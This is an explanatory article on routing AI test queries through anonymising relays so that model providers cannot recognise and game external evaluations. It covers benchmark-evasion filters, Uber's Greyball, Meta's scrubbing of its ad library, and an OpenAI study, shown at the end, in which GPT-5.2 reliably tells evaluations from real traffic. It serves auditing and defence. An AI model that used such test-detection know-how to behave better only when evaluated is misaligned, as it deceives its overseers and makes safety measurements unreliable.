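# Anonymous routing of test queries to AI models: hiding the evaluator from the provider

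## Why it matters who sends a test query

Anonymous routing of test queries is a way for an outside person or organisation (the evaluator) to test an AI model without revealing their identity to the organisation that runs it (the provider). The provider sees every query that reaches the model, so the evaluator sends its prompts through relays, participants who pass on queries and answers for someone else. The provider sees each query arrive from a relay and, if the method works, answers it as it would answer any customer.

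Anonymous routing is needed because of how outsiders test commercial models. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) note in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that an auditor often has no access to the model itself, its training data or its code, and has to work from questions and answers alone. In such a black-box test, the evaluator writes a set of test queries (prompts that serve to measure the model, not to use it), sends them through an interface that the provider offers, and computes a score from the answers, such as the share that are correct or the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The evaluator then uses a few hundred answers to its own prompts to draw a conclusion about the answers that everyone else gets.

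Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put a version of this task into symbols. Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer. The provider advertises a model that answers with probabilities $P_{spec}(y|x)$, and its servers in fact answer with probabilities $P_{actual}(y|x)$. The auditor samples prompts and tests whether the two distributions are the same. The notation has no symbol for the sender, which does no harm as long as the provider ignores the sender. If the provider does not, the probabilities become $P_{actual}(y|x,s)$, with $s$ for whoever sent the prompt, and the black-box test needs an extra assumption:

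$$P_{actual}(y|x,\text{evaluator}) = P_{actual}(y|x,\text{ordinary user})$$

The evaluator only ever sees the left-hand side. However many answers it collects under its own name, they cannot confirm the equation.

Suppose a provider advertises Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, but serves it only to evaluators it recognises and gives everyone else the much smaller 8B version. Cai and colleagues measured the two models at 78.2% and 62.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. A recognised evaluator who sends 500 of the questions will measure about 78%, give or take 3.6 points, and publish a score some 15 points above that of the model customers get. Sending 5,000 questions narrows the margin to 1.1 points but doesn't reduce the 15-point error. If the provider recognises only half of the questions as a test, the evaluator will measure about 70.5%, which is still nearly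 eight points too high (own calculations).

The deception can also happen after the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a model's commercial usefulness can conflict with its performance in audits, which gives the owner a reason to swap versions between the test and the release. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, analysed such a swap theoretically for simple yes-or-no classifiers. In their scenario, the platform shows the auditor a fair model, then installs a less fair one that gives identical answers to every question the auditor asked, so repeating the audit reveals nothing. They proved that if the platform's models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better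 than picking them at random. But the swap depends on the platform knowing which questions came from the auditor, because those are the answers it has to preserve.

### What gives an evaluator away

Sometimes the provider has no detective work to do. In regulatory settings, as Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues observe, audits are typically either declared or easy to detect. Where nobody has announced a test, a provider can still look at five kinds of signal:

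- The account. A login or API key (the code that identifies a paying customer's software) stays the same from one query to the next. Once the provider knows who holds it, it can tag the account, and it can read a whole test as a single batch.
- The payment. A card or an invoice leads to a name, or at least to a bank.
- The network address from which the query arrives. It can point to a university, a company or a government office, and often to a rough location.
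- Timing. Several hundred queries in an hour, followed by weeks of silence, look little like a person at work.
- Wording. Many benchmark questions are public, and evaluators tend to reuse the same templates around them.

The provider sees the account, payment details and network address of whoever contacts it, so a relay can substitute its own for the evaluator's. The queries keep their original timing and wording to varying degrees, and these can reveal that a test is under way even when the provider doesn't know who is running it.

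### Two documented cases

Companies have used both kinds of signal against regulators. In December 2014 the ride-hailing company Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permits. On 5 December a specialist from the city's transport bureau used the app to request a car from a concert hall four times in half an hour. Each time the app booked a ride and the driver then cancelled.

The explanation came more than two years later, on 3 March 2017, when the New York Times article *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* revealed a software tool called Greyball. According to Fortune's summary (2017), Uber tracked how people behaved in the app, traced credit-card numbers to institutions connected with the police, and drew restricted zones around municipal offices. It showed people whom it identified as regulators a fake version of the app, with "ghost cars" on the map. On 8 March Uber's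 chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, announced that the company would stop using the tool against regulators.

Portland then investigated. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber had tagged 17 rider accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and it refused 29 ride requests from the bureau's enforcement officers between 5 and 19 December 2014. The tags stayed in place until 24 April 2015. Uber admitted using Greyball to avoid the officers, so these findings are firm. In September 2017, when the city closed its investigation, Fortune (2017) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US Department of Justice had also opened a criminal inquiry.

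The bureau also checked whether the practice had continued after April 2015. On city streets, its officers posed as customers and hailed cars through the app. At the airport, they walked up to drivers in a waiting lot, where Uber could not choose which driver an officer met. A company that sent its best drivers to known officials would do better on the street than at the airport. The bureau found no marked difference, but added that a lack of evidence did not prove that nobody had used such a tool.

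The other case concerns Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported it on 31 December 2025 from internal company documents, and his article is among the winning work collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about a flood of scam advertisements, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff realised that the regulators were searching the Ad Library as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most when looking for fraudulent advertisements, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. In one memo they reported finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the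 last four days of the effort.

Meta later used the tactic in other countries. The syndicated copy in Carrier Management (2025) quotes a document about a large keyword list for each country, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also changed the library so that a new search triggered another round of enforcement on the advertisements it returned, which meant that searching for a sample was enough to clean it.

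Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that any of this was misleading. He told Reuters that the company removed the advertisements from its platforms, not just the library, and that fewer scams in the search results meant fewer scams overall. That is true of the advertisements Meta deleted, but regulators were judging the whole platform by a handful of searches, and Meta was cleaning the results of those searches more thoroughly than the rest, so the sample was not representative. The account rests on documents that Reuters reviewed, not on a finding by a court or regulator. Japan did not impose the verification rule, but it is not known whether the cleaner results were the reason.

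Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues describe the episode as Meta monitoring the keywords that regulators used. Reuters reports more broadly that the keywords came from Japanese users of the library in general, and that the later lists came from guesses about what regulators might type. On this account, Meta matched what people asked and didn't need to know who was asking, which matters for anonymous routing. A Japanese official who searched from a borrowed laptop at home would have seen the same scrubbed results. Uber's tool, by contrast, worked mainly on identity, so an officer who borrowed an untagged rider's phone would probably have got a car, at least outside the restricted zones.

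In these cases, two large companies under pressure from regulators arranged for the people checking on them to see something unrepresentative. Neither case concerns a language model, and they don't show how often AI providers do anything similar.

### Benchmark evasion

The nearest equivalent for language models is what Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. A company hosts a model and charges for access by API, the interface software uses to send prompts and receive answers. If the company advertises Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters but quietly serves the version with 70 billion, it saves computing costs on every query, and its customers see only text. Someone might expose the switch by running a well-known benchmark through the API and getting a score that is too low for the advertised model.

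To prevent that, the host puts a filter in front of its models. The filter can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each incoming prompt and compare it with the hashes of published benchmark questions, which catches exact copies. String matching catches prompts that contain a known question surrounded by other text. Comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, can catch paraphrases too. When the filter finds a match, the host sends the prompt to the genuine model or returns a stored answer from that model. If the API also reports log probabilities (how likely the model found each word of its answer), the host can supply the genuine ones. All other traffic goes to the cheap model, so the benchmark score is accurate only for a model that ordinary customers never reach.

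Cai and colleagues also describe a variant that depends less on exact wording. The host sends each query to the genuine model with probability $p$ and otherwise to the other model. It raises $p$ whenever the pattern of queries suggests an audit, such as when someone keeps repeating the same prompts.

They present benchmark evasion as something a dishonest provider might do and name no provider that has done it. Their experiments test other tricks, such as serving a compressed copy of the model or instructing a model to claim a false identity. Evasion is still plausible, though we can't infer how common it is, because matching text against a list takes little compute, the benchmarks are public, and the provider's savings grow with every customer.

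Benchmark evasion, like Meta's keyword searches, relies on the content of the query. An evaluator who sends public benchmark questions through a dozen relays will still get the genuine model and reach the wrong conclusion. Unpublished questions would get past the filter, but if they come from an account the host knows is an evaluator's, the host can recognize the test by the account instead. An evaluator therefore has to disguise both the questions and their source, and relaying hides only the source.

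### Three things to hide

Hiding who asks, hiding that the query is a test, and hiding what is asked are three different aims that are easily confused. To illustrate the differences, suppose twenty evaluators agree to forward one another's queries. They send 500 test queries, each through three relays, and four of the twenty secretly work for the provider.

Sender anonymity means that the provider cannot tell which party sent a query, and relaying provides it directly. The provider sees the account, payment details and network address of the last relay on the path, but not those of the evaluator that wrote the query. If the twenty participants take turns evenly as last relay, each account delivers about 25 of the 500 queries (own calculation), whoever wrote them. The four corrupted participants can undo part of this protection by telling the provider what they see. The officers in Portland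 lacked sender anonymity because their accounts were tagged, so every request from those accounts was recognizable as coming from an official.

Hiding that a query is a test is a stronger requirement than hiding which evaluator wrote it. Test indistinguishability holds when the provider cannot tell a test query from an ordinary one. Officers in Portland's street inspections aimed for the same effect with drivers by posing as passengers and taking a short ride before checking the driver's papers. Relaying queries among the twenty evaluators does not achieve this by itself. If the provider knows the twenty accounts, and they carry only one another's tests, it knows that all 500 queries are tests. It can then give its best behaviour to all twenty accounts, even though it cannot tell which evaluator wrote each query.

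Relaying test queries helps only if the party that contacts the provider is a plausible source of ordinary traffic, such as a customer who uses the model every day and forwards a few test queries from the same account. The queries must also look ordinary in wording and timing. The evaluator has to ensure this, because the provider can still recognize a famous benchmark question that a relay forwards unchanged.

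For some tests, hiding the sender is useful even if the provider can tell that the query is a test. A provider may have a strong reason to treat a regulator who can fine it differently from a student writing a thesis, but it cannot do so if it does not know which of them sent the query. The evaluator still gains less than it would from passing as a customer.

Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons to hide the content of a test from the provider. The first is that a provider that records test questions may later train on them, deliberately or by accident, after which the questions no longer measure how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. Their example is ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. OpenAI's model o3 was available only through an interface that OpenAI controlled, so it was tested on a "semi-private" set of the puzzles, and the fully held-out set was withheld. The second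 reason is that some tests, such as those of cyberattack skills, may themselves contain dangerous material.

Relaying does not help with this third aim. Encryption can hide a prompt from the relays, but the provider's model has to read the prompt to answer it. An evaluator who sent the held-out puzzles through twenty strangers would conceal its own name but still give the provider the puzzles.

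## How a query travels through several relays

The twenty evaluators who agreed to forward one another's queries need to keep the provider from learning who wrote each query. Because four of the twenty work for the provider, the other participants must not learn it either. Suppose each of the twenty has an ordinary paid account with the provider, and the sixteen honest evaluators write all 500 test queries. No published design appears to have evaluators relay test queries for one another, so this example combines techniques from networks built for e-mail, web browsing and, more recently, language models.

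### Why one relay is not enough

The simplest method uses a single relay. Evaluator A encrypts its query so that only evaluator B can read it. B submits the query from its own account and sends the answer back to A. Kuhn, Beck and Strufe (2019) explain in *Breaking and (Partially) Fixing Provably Secure Onion Routing* that a sender who can trust such a relay hides among everyone using it at the same time. This group is the sender's anonymity set, meaning all the parties that, as far as the observer can tell, might have sent the query.

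But B knows who wrote the query and what it contains. If A picks B at random from the other nineteen evaluators, there is a 4 in 19 chance (21%) that B works for the provider. The provider would identify the writer of about 105 of the 500 queries (own calculations).

Onion routing replaces the single relay with a chain, and A encrypts the query so that no relay learns both facts. Kuhn and colleagues assume that at least one relay on the path is honest, since a provider that controls all of them can trace the packet back to A step by step. With three different relays chosen at random, the chance that all three are corrupted is 4/19 × 3/18 × 2/17, or 0.4%, which is about two of the 500 queries (own calculations). The provider can sometimes trace a packet with fewer corrupted relays by comparing when packets pass the first and last relays. Some networks delay packets to make this harder.

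### One query, there and back

A starts with a list of the participants and their public keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with a participant's public key, but only that participant has the private key that decrypts it. A picks three relays, B, C and D, and wraps its query $m$ in three layers, beginning with the innermost:

$$O = E_B\big(C,\; E_C\big(D,\; E_D(\text{provider},\; m)\big)\big)$$

Here $E_B(\ldots)$ stands for encryption that only B can undo. A sends the packet $O$ to B, and then:

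1. B, the entry relay, removes the outer layer. It finds C's address and an inner packet that it cannot read, and forwards that packet to C.
2. C removes the next layer, finds D's address, and forwards the rest to D.
3. D, the exit relay, removes the last layer and finds the query and the name of the provider. It submits the query from its own account, just as it would submit one of its own.
4. The provider's model answers D.

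The provider does not have to cooperate or even know that the relays exist. *A Framework for Provably Secure Onion Routing against a Global Adversary* (Scherer, Weis and Strufe, 2024) calls this the service model, as opposed to networks in which the receiver is itself a relay.

A packet that lost a layer at each relay would get shorter, and an observer could use the lengths to match packets entering a relay with those leaving it. Onion networks therefore usually pad every packet to one fixed length, which limits how long a query can be and how many relays a path can have. Relays also drop exact copies of packets they have already processed. Otherwise an attacker could resend a packet through an honest relay and watch for the output that appeared twice.

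The answer has to reach A even though A's identity is hidden from D. *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1981) solved this problem with an untraceable return address, which Scherer and colleagues describe as an envelope that the sender prepares in advance. A puts the envelope with the query, in the part that only D can open, and D attaches the provider's answer to it. The envelope contains the route back to A in layers, so each relay can read only the next stop. Each relay also changes the encryption of the answer, and A can undo all the changes at the end because A prepared the keys.

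Tor, the best-known onion routing network, uses circuits, which are paths through the relays that stay open for a whole exchange (Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, *Tor*, 2004). Each relay keeps a record of its neighbours on the circuit, and the answer returns along the same path.

Packet formats are easy to get wrong. Kuhn and colleagues found an attack on HORNET, a high-speed onion routing protocol with a published security proof, that could link senders to their receivers and to large parts of their messages. A family of protocols had relied on the same flawed method of proof. Their repaired version covered messages in only one direction, and they left replies to later work. Evaluators need replies, so they would need a format whose proof covers both directions. The framework of Scherer and colleagues includes such formats among its sixteen variants.

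Some formats check the message for tampering only at the last relay. If B and D both work for the provider, B can damage A's packet, and D will recognise it when it arrives. According to Scherer and colleagues, this does less harm in the service model, because the damage can destroy both the message and the receiver's address. D then learns that A sent something, but not what it was.

The table lists what each party learns from its own part of the exchange, before anyone compares notes.

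| Party | Receives the query from | Sends it to | Can read the query and answer? | Knows that A wrote the query? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (entry relay) | A | C | No | Not for certain |
| C (middle relay) | B | D | No | No |
| D (exit relay) | C | The provider | Yes | No |
| Provider | D | No one | Yes | No |

B cannot be certain that A created a packet it sends, because all twenty evaluators relay for one another. The packet may have started with someone else, provided that its format hides how many relays it has already passed. In a network whose users don't relay, the entry relay could identify A as the sender.

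D can read the query, which is a problem if A wants to keep its questions confidential. Ethereum IPTF, a group that publishes privacy guidance for institutions using the Ethereum blockchain, notes that exit relays can read the final message unless the sender encrypts it all the way to the destination with HTTPS, the standard protection for web traffic. A could open an HTTPS connection to the provider through D, but the provider would expect an API key inside that connection, and A would have to supply its own. Unless A can get an account that can't be traced back to it, it must either let D read the query or let the provider see its account. For the same reason, an evaluator gains little by running its usual test over Tor, which would hide its network address but not its account and payment details.

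### Delays, batches and decoys

In plain onion routing, a relay forwards each packet as soon as it can. If the 500 queries go out over an hour and each passes through three relays, each of the twenty participants forwards about 75 queries, or one every 48 seconds (own calculations, not counting the answers). If B forwards a packet a few milliseconds after receiving it, an observer can match the two without breaking any encryption, because nothing else passed through B at that moment. The provider always sees the end of the path, and a corrupted entry relay can report the start.

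Melloni, Stam and Ytrehus (2025), in *On Evaluating Anonymity of Onion Routing*, write that networks such as Tor are meant to provide a practical level of anonymity without an unacceptable delay. Mix networks provide more protection but add more delay. Chaum's original relays, which he called mixes, collect a batch of messages, decrypt them and send them out together. If each relay in the example waited for ten queries and then shuffled them, an observer watching one honest relay would have a one-in-ten chance of picking out A's query. But at one query every 48 seconds, the average query would wait 3.6 minutes at each relay and almost 11 minutes over the whole path (own calculations).

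A newer method gives each message its own random delay. *The Loopix Anonymity System* (2017) introduced a mix network of this kind, with delivery times of a few seconds. Its relays draw the delays from an exponential distribution, for which

$$\Pr(X > t+s \mid X > t) = \Pr(X > s)$$

A message that has already waited for time $t$ has the same chance of waiting another $s$ as one that has just arrived. When a message leaves the relay, it is equally likely to be any of the messages that were inside, so an observer can't use the order of arrival to work out which one left.

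Random delay hides a packet only if other packets are in the relay at the same time. The average number inside equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average delay. With one query every 48 seconds and an average delay of 0.2 seconds, a setting from a deployed mix network, each relay would hold 0.004 queries on average, so the delay would hide almost nothing. The evaluators could raise the average delay to eight minutes per relay, so that each relay would hold about ten queries on average (own calculations). They could tolerate this better than people chatting with a model, because a benchmark score doesn't depend on how quickly the answers arrive. A test consisting of a long conversation would be slow, since each turn has to wait for the one before.

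The alternative is to send decoys. Loopix uses drop messages, which the destination discards, and loop messages, which travel through the network and back to their sender (*Reliable and Private Anonymous Routing for Satellite Constellations*, 2026). A more recent design, *Echomix* (2025), makes every exchange a round trip and keeps traffic volume constant whether the packets are real or decoys, so an observer cannot tell from the volume when A is running a test. If each of the twenty evaluators sent 2.5 decoys a second, each relay would hold about 1.5 packets at any moment, even with the 0.2-second delay. At 31 kilobytes per packet, each evaluator would upload about 6.7 gigabytes of its own decoys a day (own calculations). That is a lot of traffic to hide 500 queries, but an organisation with a normal internet connection could handle it.

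The delay, decoy rate and packet size in these calculations come from *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (Liao, 2025), which adapts Echomix for language models in a design called funion. The user leaves an encrypted prompt with a storage service and sends a second service a ticket to fetch it. The second service runs the model and stores the result in a new place, where the user collects it. It releases results only at fixed intervals, so the time the model needed reveals little about the prompt.

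One query takes five round trips through the mix network, each with nine random delays, which add about 9 seconds in total. If the prompt and answer are 200 tokens (word fragments) each, the user would wait 13 seconds, including those 9. With a 2,000-token answer, the wait would be about 48 seconds, but the network would still add only 9. Liao calculated these figures from published settings and benchmarks, not from measurements of a running system.

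Evaluators could use only part of this design to test a commercial model. In funion, the service that runs the model is a node inside the network, and Liao's threat model excludes services that deliberately return wrong results. A provider that might cheat and does not want to join a mix network would still receive its queries from an ordinary exit relay, where the mixing would have to end.

### PlanetServe's protocol

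*PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a complete system for routing test queries anonymously. In this research prototype, organisations contribute servers, called model nodes, to run open models, and users send prompts to these nodes through other users. A committee of verification nodes, run by bodies such as university research teams, keeps the lists of participants and tests the model nodes with prompts that travel over the same routes as everyone else's. The model nodes correspond to the provider, the committee to the evaluator, and the ordinary users to the relays.

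1. A new user registers its network address and public key with the committee and downloads a list of users and a list of model nodes. More than two-thirds of the verification nodes must sign the lists, so a single corrupted node cannot hand a newcomer a list made up of its accomplices. The committee may divide the network into regions, but only if each has enough users to hide a sender, for example more than 1,000.
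2. The user picks three other users and sends a short set-up message through them by onion routing. The third user becomes a proxy, which is PlanetServe's name for an exit relay. All three store a path number and the addresses of their neighbours on the path. The user repeats this until it has at least $n$ proxies.
3. To send a prompt, the user splits it into $n$ pieces, called cloves, and sends one along each path. Each proxy passes its clove straight to the chosen model node, which can restore the prompt as soon as it has any $k$ of the cloves. The prompt contains the addresses of the proxies but nothing about the user.
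4. The model node splits its answer in the same way and sends one clove to each proxy. The cloves travel back along the stored paths, and the user restores the answer from $k$ of them.

The answer also contains the model node's address, so the user can send follow-up prompts to the same machine, which can reuse its earlier computation.

After the set-up, relays forward each clove by looking up its path number and no longer remove layers of encryption. This is fast, but two corrupted relays on the same path can recognise a clove by its path number, whereas onion encryption would make it look different at each relay.

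PlanetServe's way of generating the number also looks risky, because it hashes only the user and the last relay on the path. Someone who saw the number and had the user list could hash every possible pair until one matched, which would take at most 380 attempts for twenty participants (own calculation). Adding a secret random value to the hash would prevent this, but the protocol's description doesn't include one.

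### Splitting a message into four pieces

PlanetServe's prototype uses $n = 4$ and $k = 3$, so any three of the four cloves are enough to recover the message. The sender encrypts the message with AES, a standard cipher, under a fresh key $K$. It then splits the encrypted message with one method and the key with another, and puts one piece of each into every clove.

For the key it uses Shamir's secret sharing. Take a toy key, $K = 7$, and do all arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The sender picks two random numbers, say 4 and 3, and forms the curve

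$$q(x) = 7 + 4x + 3x^2 \pmod{17}$$

The four shares are the curve's values at 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 14, 10, 12 and 3. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three shares recover the key. If the third clove gets lost, the receiver computes $14 \cdot 14 + 15 \cdot 10 + 6 \cdot 3 = 364$ and divides by 17, which leaves the key, 7, as the remainder. The multipliers 14, 15 and 6 depend only on which cloves arrived. Someone with only two shares learns nothing about the key, because each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one curve through both points (own example).

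The sender splits the encrypted message with Rabin's information dispersal algorithm, which can use the same arithmetic. Pieces of the message replace the key and the two random numbers, so each fragment is only a third as long as the message. The fragments reveal some information about the encrypted message, but nobody can read it without $K$. For a 3,000-byte prompt and a 32-byte key, each clove carries 1,032 bytes. The four cloves total 4,128 bytes, compared with 12,000 for four full copies (own calculations).

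Splitting also protects against relays that go offline. If each relay fails with probability $f$ during an exchange, a path of three works with probability $p = (1-f)^3$, and Fang and colleagues give the chance that enough cloves arrive as

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

If 3% of relays fail, a single path works 91.3% of the time, and at least three of four paths work 95.9% of the time. Out of 500 queries, the evaluators would lose about 44 with a single path and 20 with cloves. If any two cloves were enough to rebuild the message, they would lose only one or two queries, but each clove would be half as long as the message and an attacker would need only two of them to read it. When three of four cloves are needed, splitting the message becomes less reliable than using a single path once more than about 8% of relays fail. At 10%, a single path works 72.9% of the time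 and the split message gets through 70.2% of the time (own calculations).

### Why not onion routing alone?

Fang and colleagues give three reasons for not simply using onion routing, and the best is reliability. Ordinary users switch off their computers, and one missing relay breaks an onion path. In a simulated network of 3,119 nodes, with 200 nodes joining or leaving each minute, PlanetServe kept delivering most messages while onion routing deteriorated badly. This would be much less of a problem for twenty institutions with permanent servers.

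Fang and colleagues also object that the first relay on an onion path can identify the sender with certainty. But PlanetServe's first relays also receive cloves directly from the user's address. The only reason to doubt that this user wrote the prompt is that all users relay for one another, which would be equally true of onion routing among the twenty evaluators. In Fang and colleagues' own simulation of anonymity, PlanetServe did only slightly better than onion routing when few relays were corrupted.

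The remaining objection, that onion relays are slow because each must decrypt the entire message with public-key cryptography, applies to networks that wrap every message separately in public-key layers. Tor instead does its public-key work while setting up a circuit, much as PlanetServe does while setting up its paths.

PlanetServe's measured overhead is small. On average, a model node took 0.273 milliseconds to prepare the cloves, and a user's desktop computer took 0.302 milliseconds to decrypt them. To measure routing, Fang and colleagues rented 14 cloud servers and sent realistic prompts over paths with each relay in a different data centre. Within the United States, setting up a path took 169 milliseconds on average, and routing over an existing path took 93 milliseconds. Across four continents, setup averaged 577 milliseconds and routing 920 milliseconds. The slowest of these averages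 is about a tenth of the delay Liao estimated for funion, but PlanetServe doesn't delay or shuffle packets, so it offers little protection against someone who can time both ends of a path.

PlanetServe cannot keep a prompt split all the way to a commercial provider. Its model nodes run PlanetServe's software, which collects the cloves and restores the prompt, but a company's API takes a complete prompt from one paying account. One of the relays would therefore have to collect the cloves, restore the prompt and submit it, and that relay would see as much as D does in the example.

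### Evaluators or ordinary users as relays

The evaluators could relay queries only for one another, or they could recruit ordinary users as relays, as PlanetServe does. A closed group can vet its members and have them sign confidentiality agreements, which matters because whoever runs an exit relay can read the questions. Members also have a reason to keep their servers running, since each needs the others to forward its queries. But a group of twenty can hide a sender among at most twenty parties, and a provider that knows their accounts can tell that their queries are tests.

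PlanetServe's splitting also works poorly for a small group. Sending each query along four separate paths of three relays would involve twelve of the other nineteen evaluators, and on average two or three of those twelve would be working for the provider (own calculations).

Ordinary users can offer a much larger anonymity set, and their normal traffic helps hide the test queries, but they are harder to recruit. PlanetServe has no system-wide reward for users who relay, and its proxies don't need an account with the model node. A customer who forwarded test queries to a commercial provider would be letting the evaluator use their paid account, which the provider might suspend if the test asked for dangerous material. Volunteers would therefore need to know what they were forwarding, and would probably need compensation.

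Tor already has millions of users, and Ethereum IPTF describes it as an advantage that neither the institution nor the service it contacts controls these users. But the addresses of Tor's exit relays are public, so a service can block them.

PlanetServe's committee is the nearest published example of evaluators who send test queries through other people, and it relies on ordinary users. No published design is for evaluators alone, perhaps because research on external testing has concentrated on protecting the company that owns the model. Bucknall and colleagues found that many proposals for private or secure audits neglect the evaluator's privacy. One proposal requires the owner to view and approve all the audit code. Two others use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a claim about its model without revealing the model, but they assume the owner can see the whole audit.

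A route can also combine the two kinds of relay, because the provider deals only with the exit relay. B and C could be evaluators who have agreed to keep records confidential, and D could be an ordinary customer. The group would then need volunteers only for the last step, but those volunteers would be the ones reading the queries and risking their accounts.

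## What still gives a test away after relaying

Even if all twenty evaluators are honest, every relay works as intended, and nothing leaks to the provider from inside the network, the provider still sees each query's text, its arrival time and the account that submitted it. This information can be enough to expose a test, even if it doesn't reveal which evaluator wrote it.

### Who acts as the exit relay

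If only evaluators act as exit relays, a provider that knows their twenty accounts can treat every query from them as a test. It still can't tell who wrote each query, but it can rule out the owner of the account that delivered it, because senders always pick other participants as relays. This shrinks the anonymity set from twenty to nineteen. The evaluators could remove this clue by having each sender act as its own exit for one in twenty of its queries, so that every account delivers the same mixture of everyone's queries (own calculation).

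Ordinary customers make better exits because their accounts carry other traffic. Suppose that 1,000 test queries arrive among 1,000,000 queries in total, and that the provider has a detector that flags 90% of tests and 1% of ordinary queries. The probability that a flagged query is really a test is

$$P(\text{test}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.90 \times 1{,}000}{0.90 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 999{,}000} = \frac{900}{10{,}890} \approx 8\%$$

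So about eleven of every twelve flagged queries come from ordinary use (own calculations).

How much this protects the evaluator depends on what the provider does with flagged queries. If it refuses to answer them or closes the accounts that sent them, it will annoy eleven customers for each test it stops. But a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model can send every flagged query to the genuine model instead. It then gives up its savings on 1.1% of its traffic, and 900 of the 1,000 tests get the genuine model.

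In the earlier Llama 3 example, where the genuine model scored 78.2% and the cheap one 62.8%, the evaluator would measure 76.7% (own calculation), which is almost as misleading as if the provider had recognised every test. For this kind of cheating, false alarms affect only the provider's costs. The error in the score depends on the share of tests that the detector catches, and adding ordinary traffic does not lower that share.

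### Borrowing someone else's account

A commercial API requires a paying account, and even free chatbot websites often ask who the user is. *ProxyGPT* (Pham, Sheffey and colleagues, July 2024) found that six of nine popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, required users to verify their identity, typically with an email address or phone number. ChatGPT had recently introduced a mode without a login, but it was unavailable in some places and didn't work over Tor.

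ProxyGPT is a prototype that gets around this by using volunteers' accounts:

1. A volunteer installs a browser extension and logs in to a chatbot as usual. A server called the coordinator, which people reach through Tor, keeps a list of volunteers.
2. A user picks a volunteer and sends an encrypted query through the coordinator. The coordinator can't read the query, and the volunteer can't see the user's network address.
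3. The extension submits the query from the volunteer's account and sends back the answer, again encrypted.

The user pays one electronic coin per query. Volunteers earn the coins by passing checks on their honesty. The coordinator signs each coin without seeing its serial number, using Chaum's blind signature technique. When someone spends the coin, the coordinator can recognise its own signature but can't tell who received the coin. No bank card is involved, but an evaluator with 500 queries would need to earn 500 coins by answering other people's queries.

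An evaluator also needs to know that the answers are genuine, because a volunteer could save money by asking a cheaper chatbot. A recording of the volunteer's web session doesn't prove that they are. The browser and the chatbot's server share the key that protects the session, so the volunteer could use that key to forge a convincing record.

ProxyGPT therefore uses TLSNotary, a protocol in which an independent party, the notary, holds part of the browser's key. The volunteer and the notary encrypt the query together, without the notary seeing its text. The volunteer must commit to a record of the session before receiving the notary's part of the key, so they can't forge the record once they have the whole key. The volunteer can then prove what the server sent without the chatbot company's cooperation.

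These proofs are slow. An ordinary answer takes 15 seconds on average, but a check with TLSNotary can take two minutes. ProxyGPT therefore requires proofs only in regular audits and otherwise relies on a simple reputation system, so most answers come without proof. Even a proof establishes only which server sent the answer, so the evaluator still doesn't know which model produced it.

Pham and colleagues also interviewed people about the prototype. Participants felt it gave them more privacy than an ordinary chatbot, especially when they hesitated to reveal their identity, and they accepted the longer wait. But their impressions are weak evidence of what a provider could work out.

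ProxyGPT has further weaknesses when used for testing. The volunteer reads every query, as D does in the twenty-evaluator example. A provider can also pose as a user, send queries that contain a random string, and watch which accounts submit them. By repeating this, it could identify many volunteers and give their accounts special treatment. ChatGPT's memory feature also uses earlier conversations to personalise later ones, so volunteers would need to turn it off to keep their own history from affecting the results.

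Volunteers could also lose their accounts. Pham and colleagues argued in 2024 that forwarding queries didn't in itself violate any provider's terms of service, and they expected providers to be reasonable about it. But providers can restrict an account even if its owner hasn't broken a rule.

Providers have since had more reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial services that resell access to its Claude models through large networks of fraudulent accounts. The resellers offered a way around Anthropic's refusal to sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Some AI companies used these services for distillation, which means collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. A volunteer network for evaluators would use honest accounts for a different purpose, but the provider would still see many unrelated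 accounts submitting prompts that someone else wrote.

Some resellers operate openly, and an evaluator could send its queries through one. The provider would see the reseller's account, which also carries the traffic of many ordinary customers. But the reseller knows who is paying and decides which model answers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 28 model endpoints (the addresses customers send queries to) on six such platforms and found that seven gave answers statistically inconsistent with the official version. If an evaluator got a suspiciously low score through a reseller, it wouldn't know whether to blame the reseller or the provider.

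None of these arrangements works for a model, or a version with weaker safeguards, that the provider offers only to customers it has identified and approved. One of those customers would have to act as the exit relay, which would put its own access at risk, and the provider would have a short list of suspects.

### Recognising a test from its text

The wording of a prompt can give a test away even if the exit account looks ordinary. Filters catch known questions by comparing prompts with published benchmarks, and language models can also recognise tests without having a list of them.

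In a study at OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave the company's GPT-5.2 model complete records of its own conversations and asked it to classify each as ordinary traffic or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each of six groups of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations.

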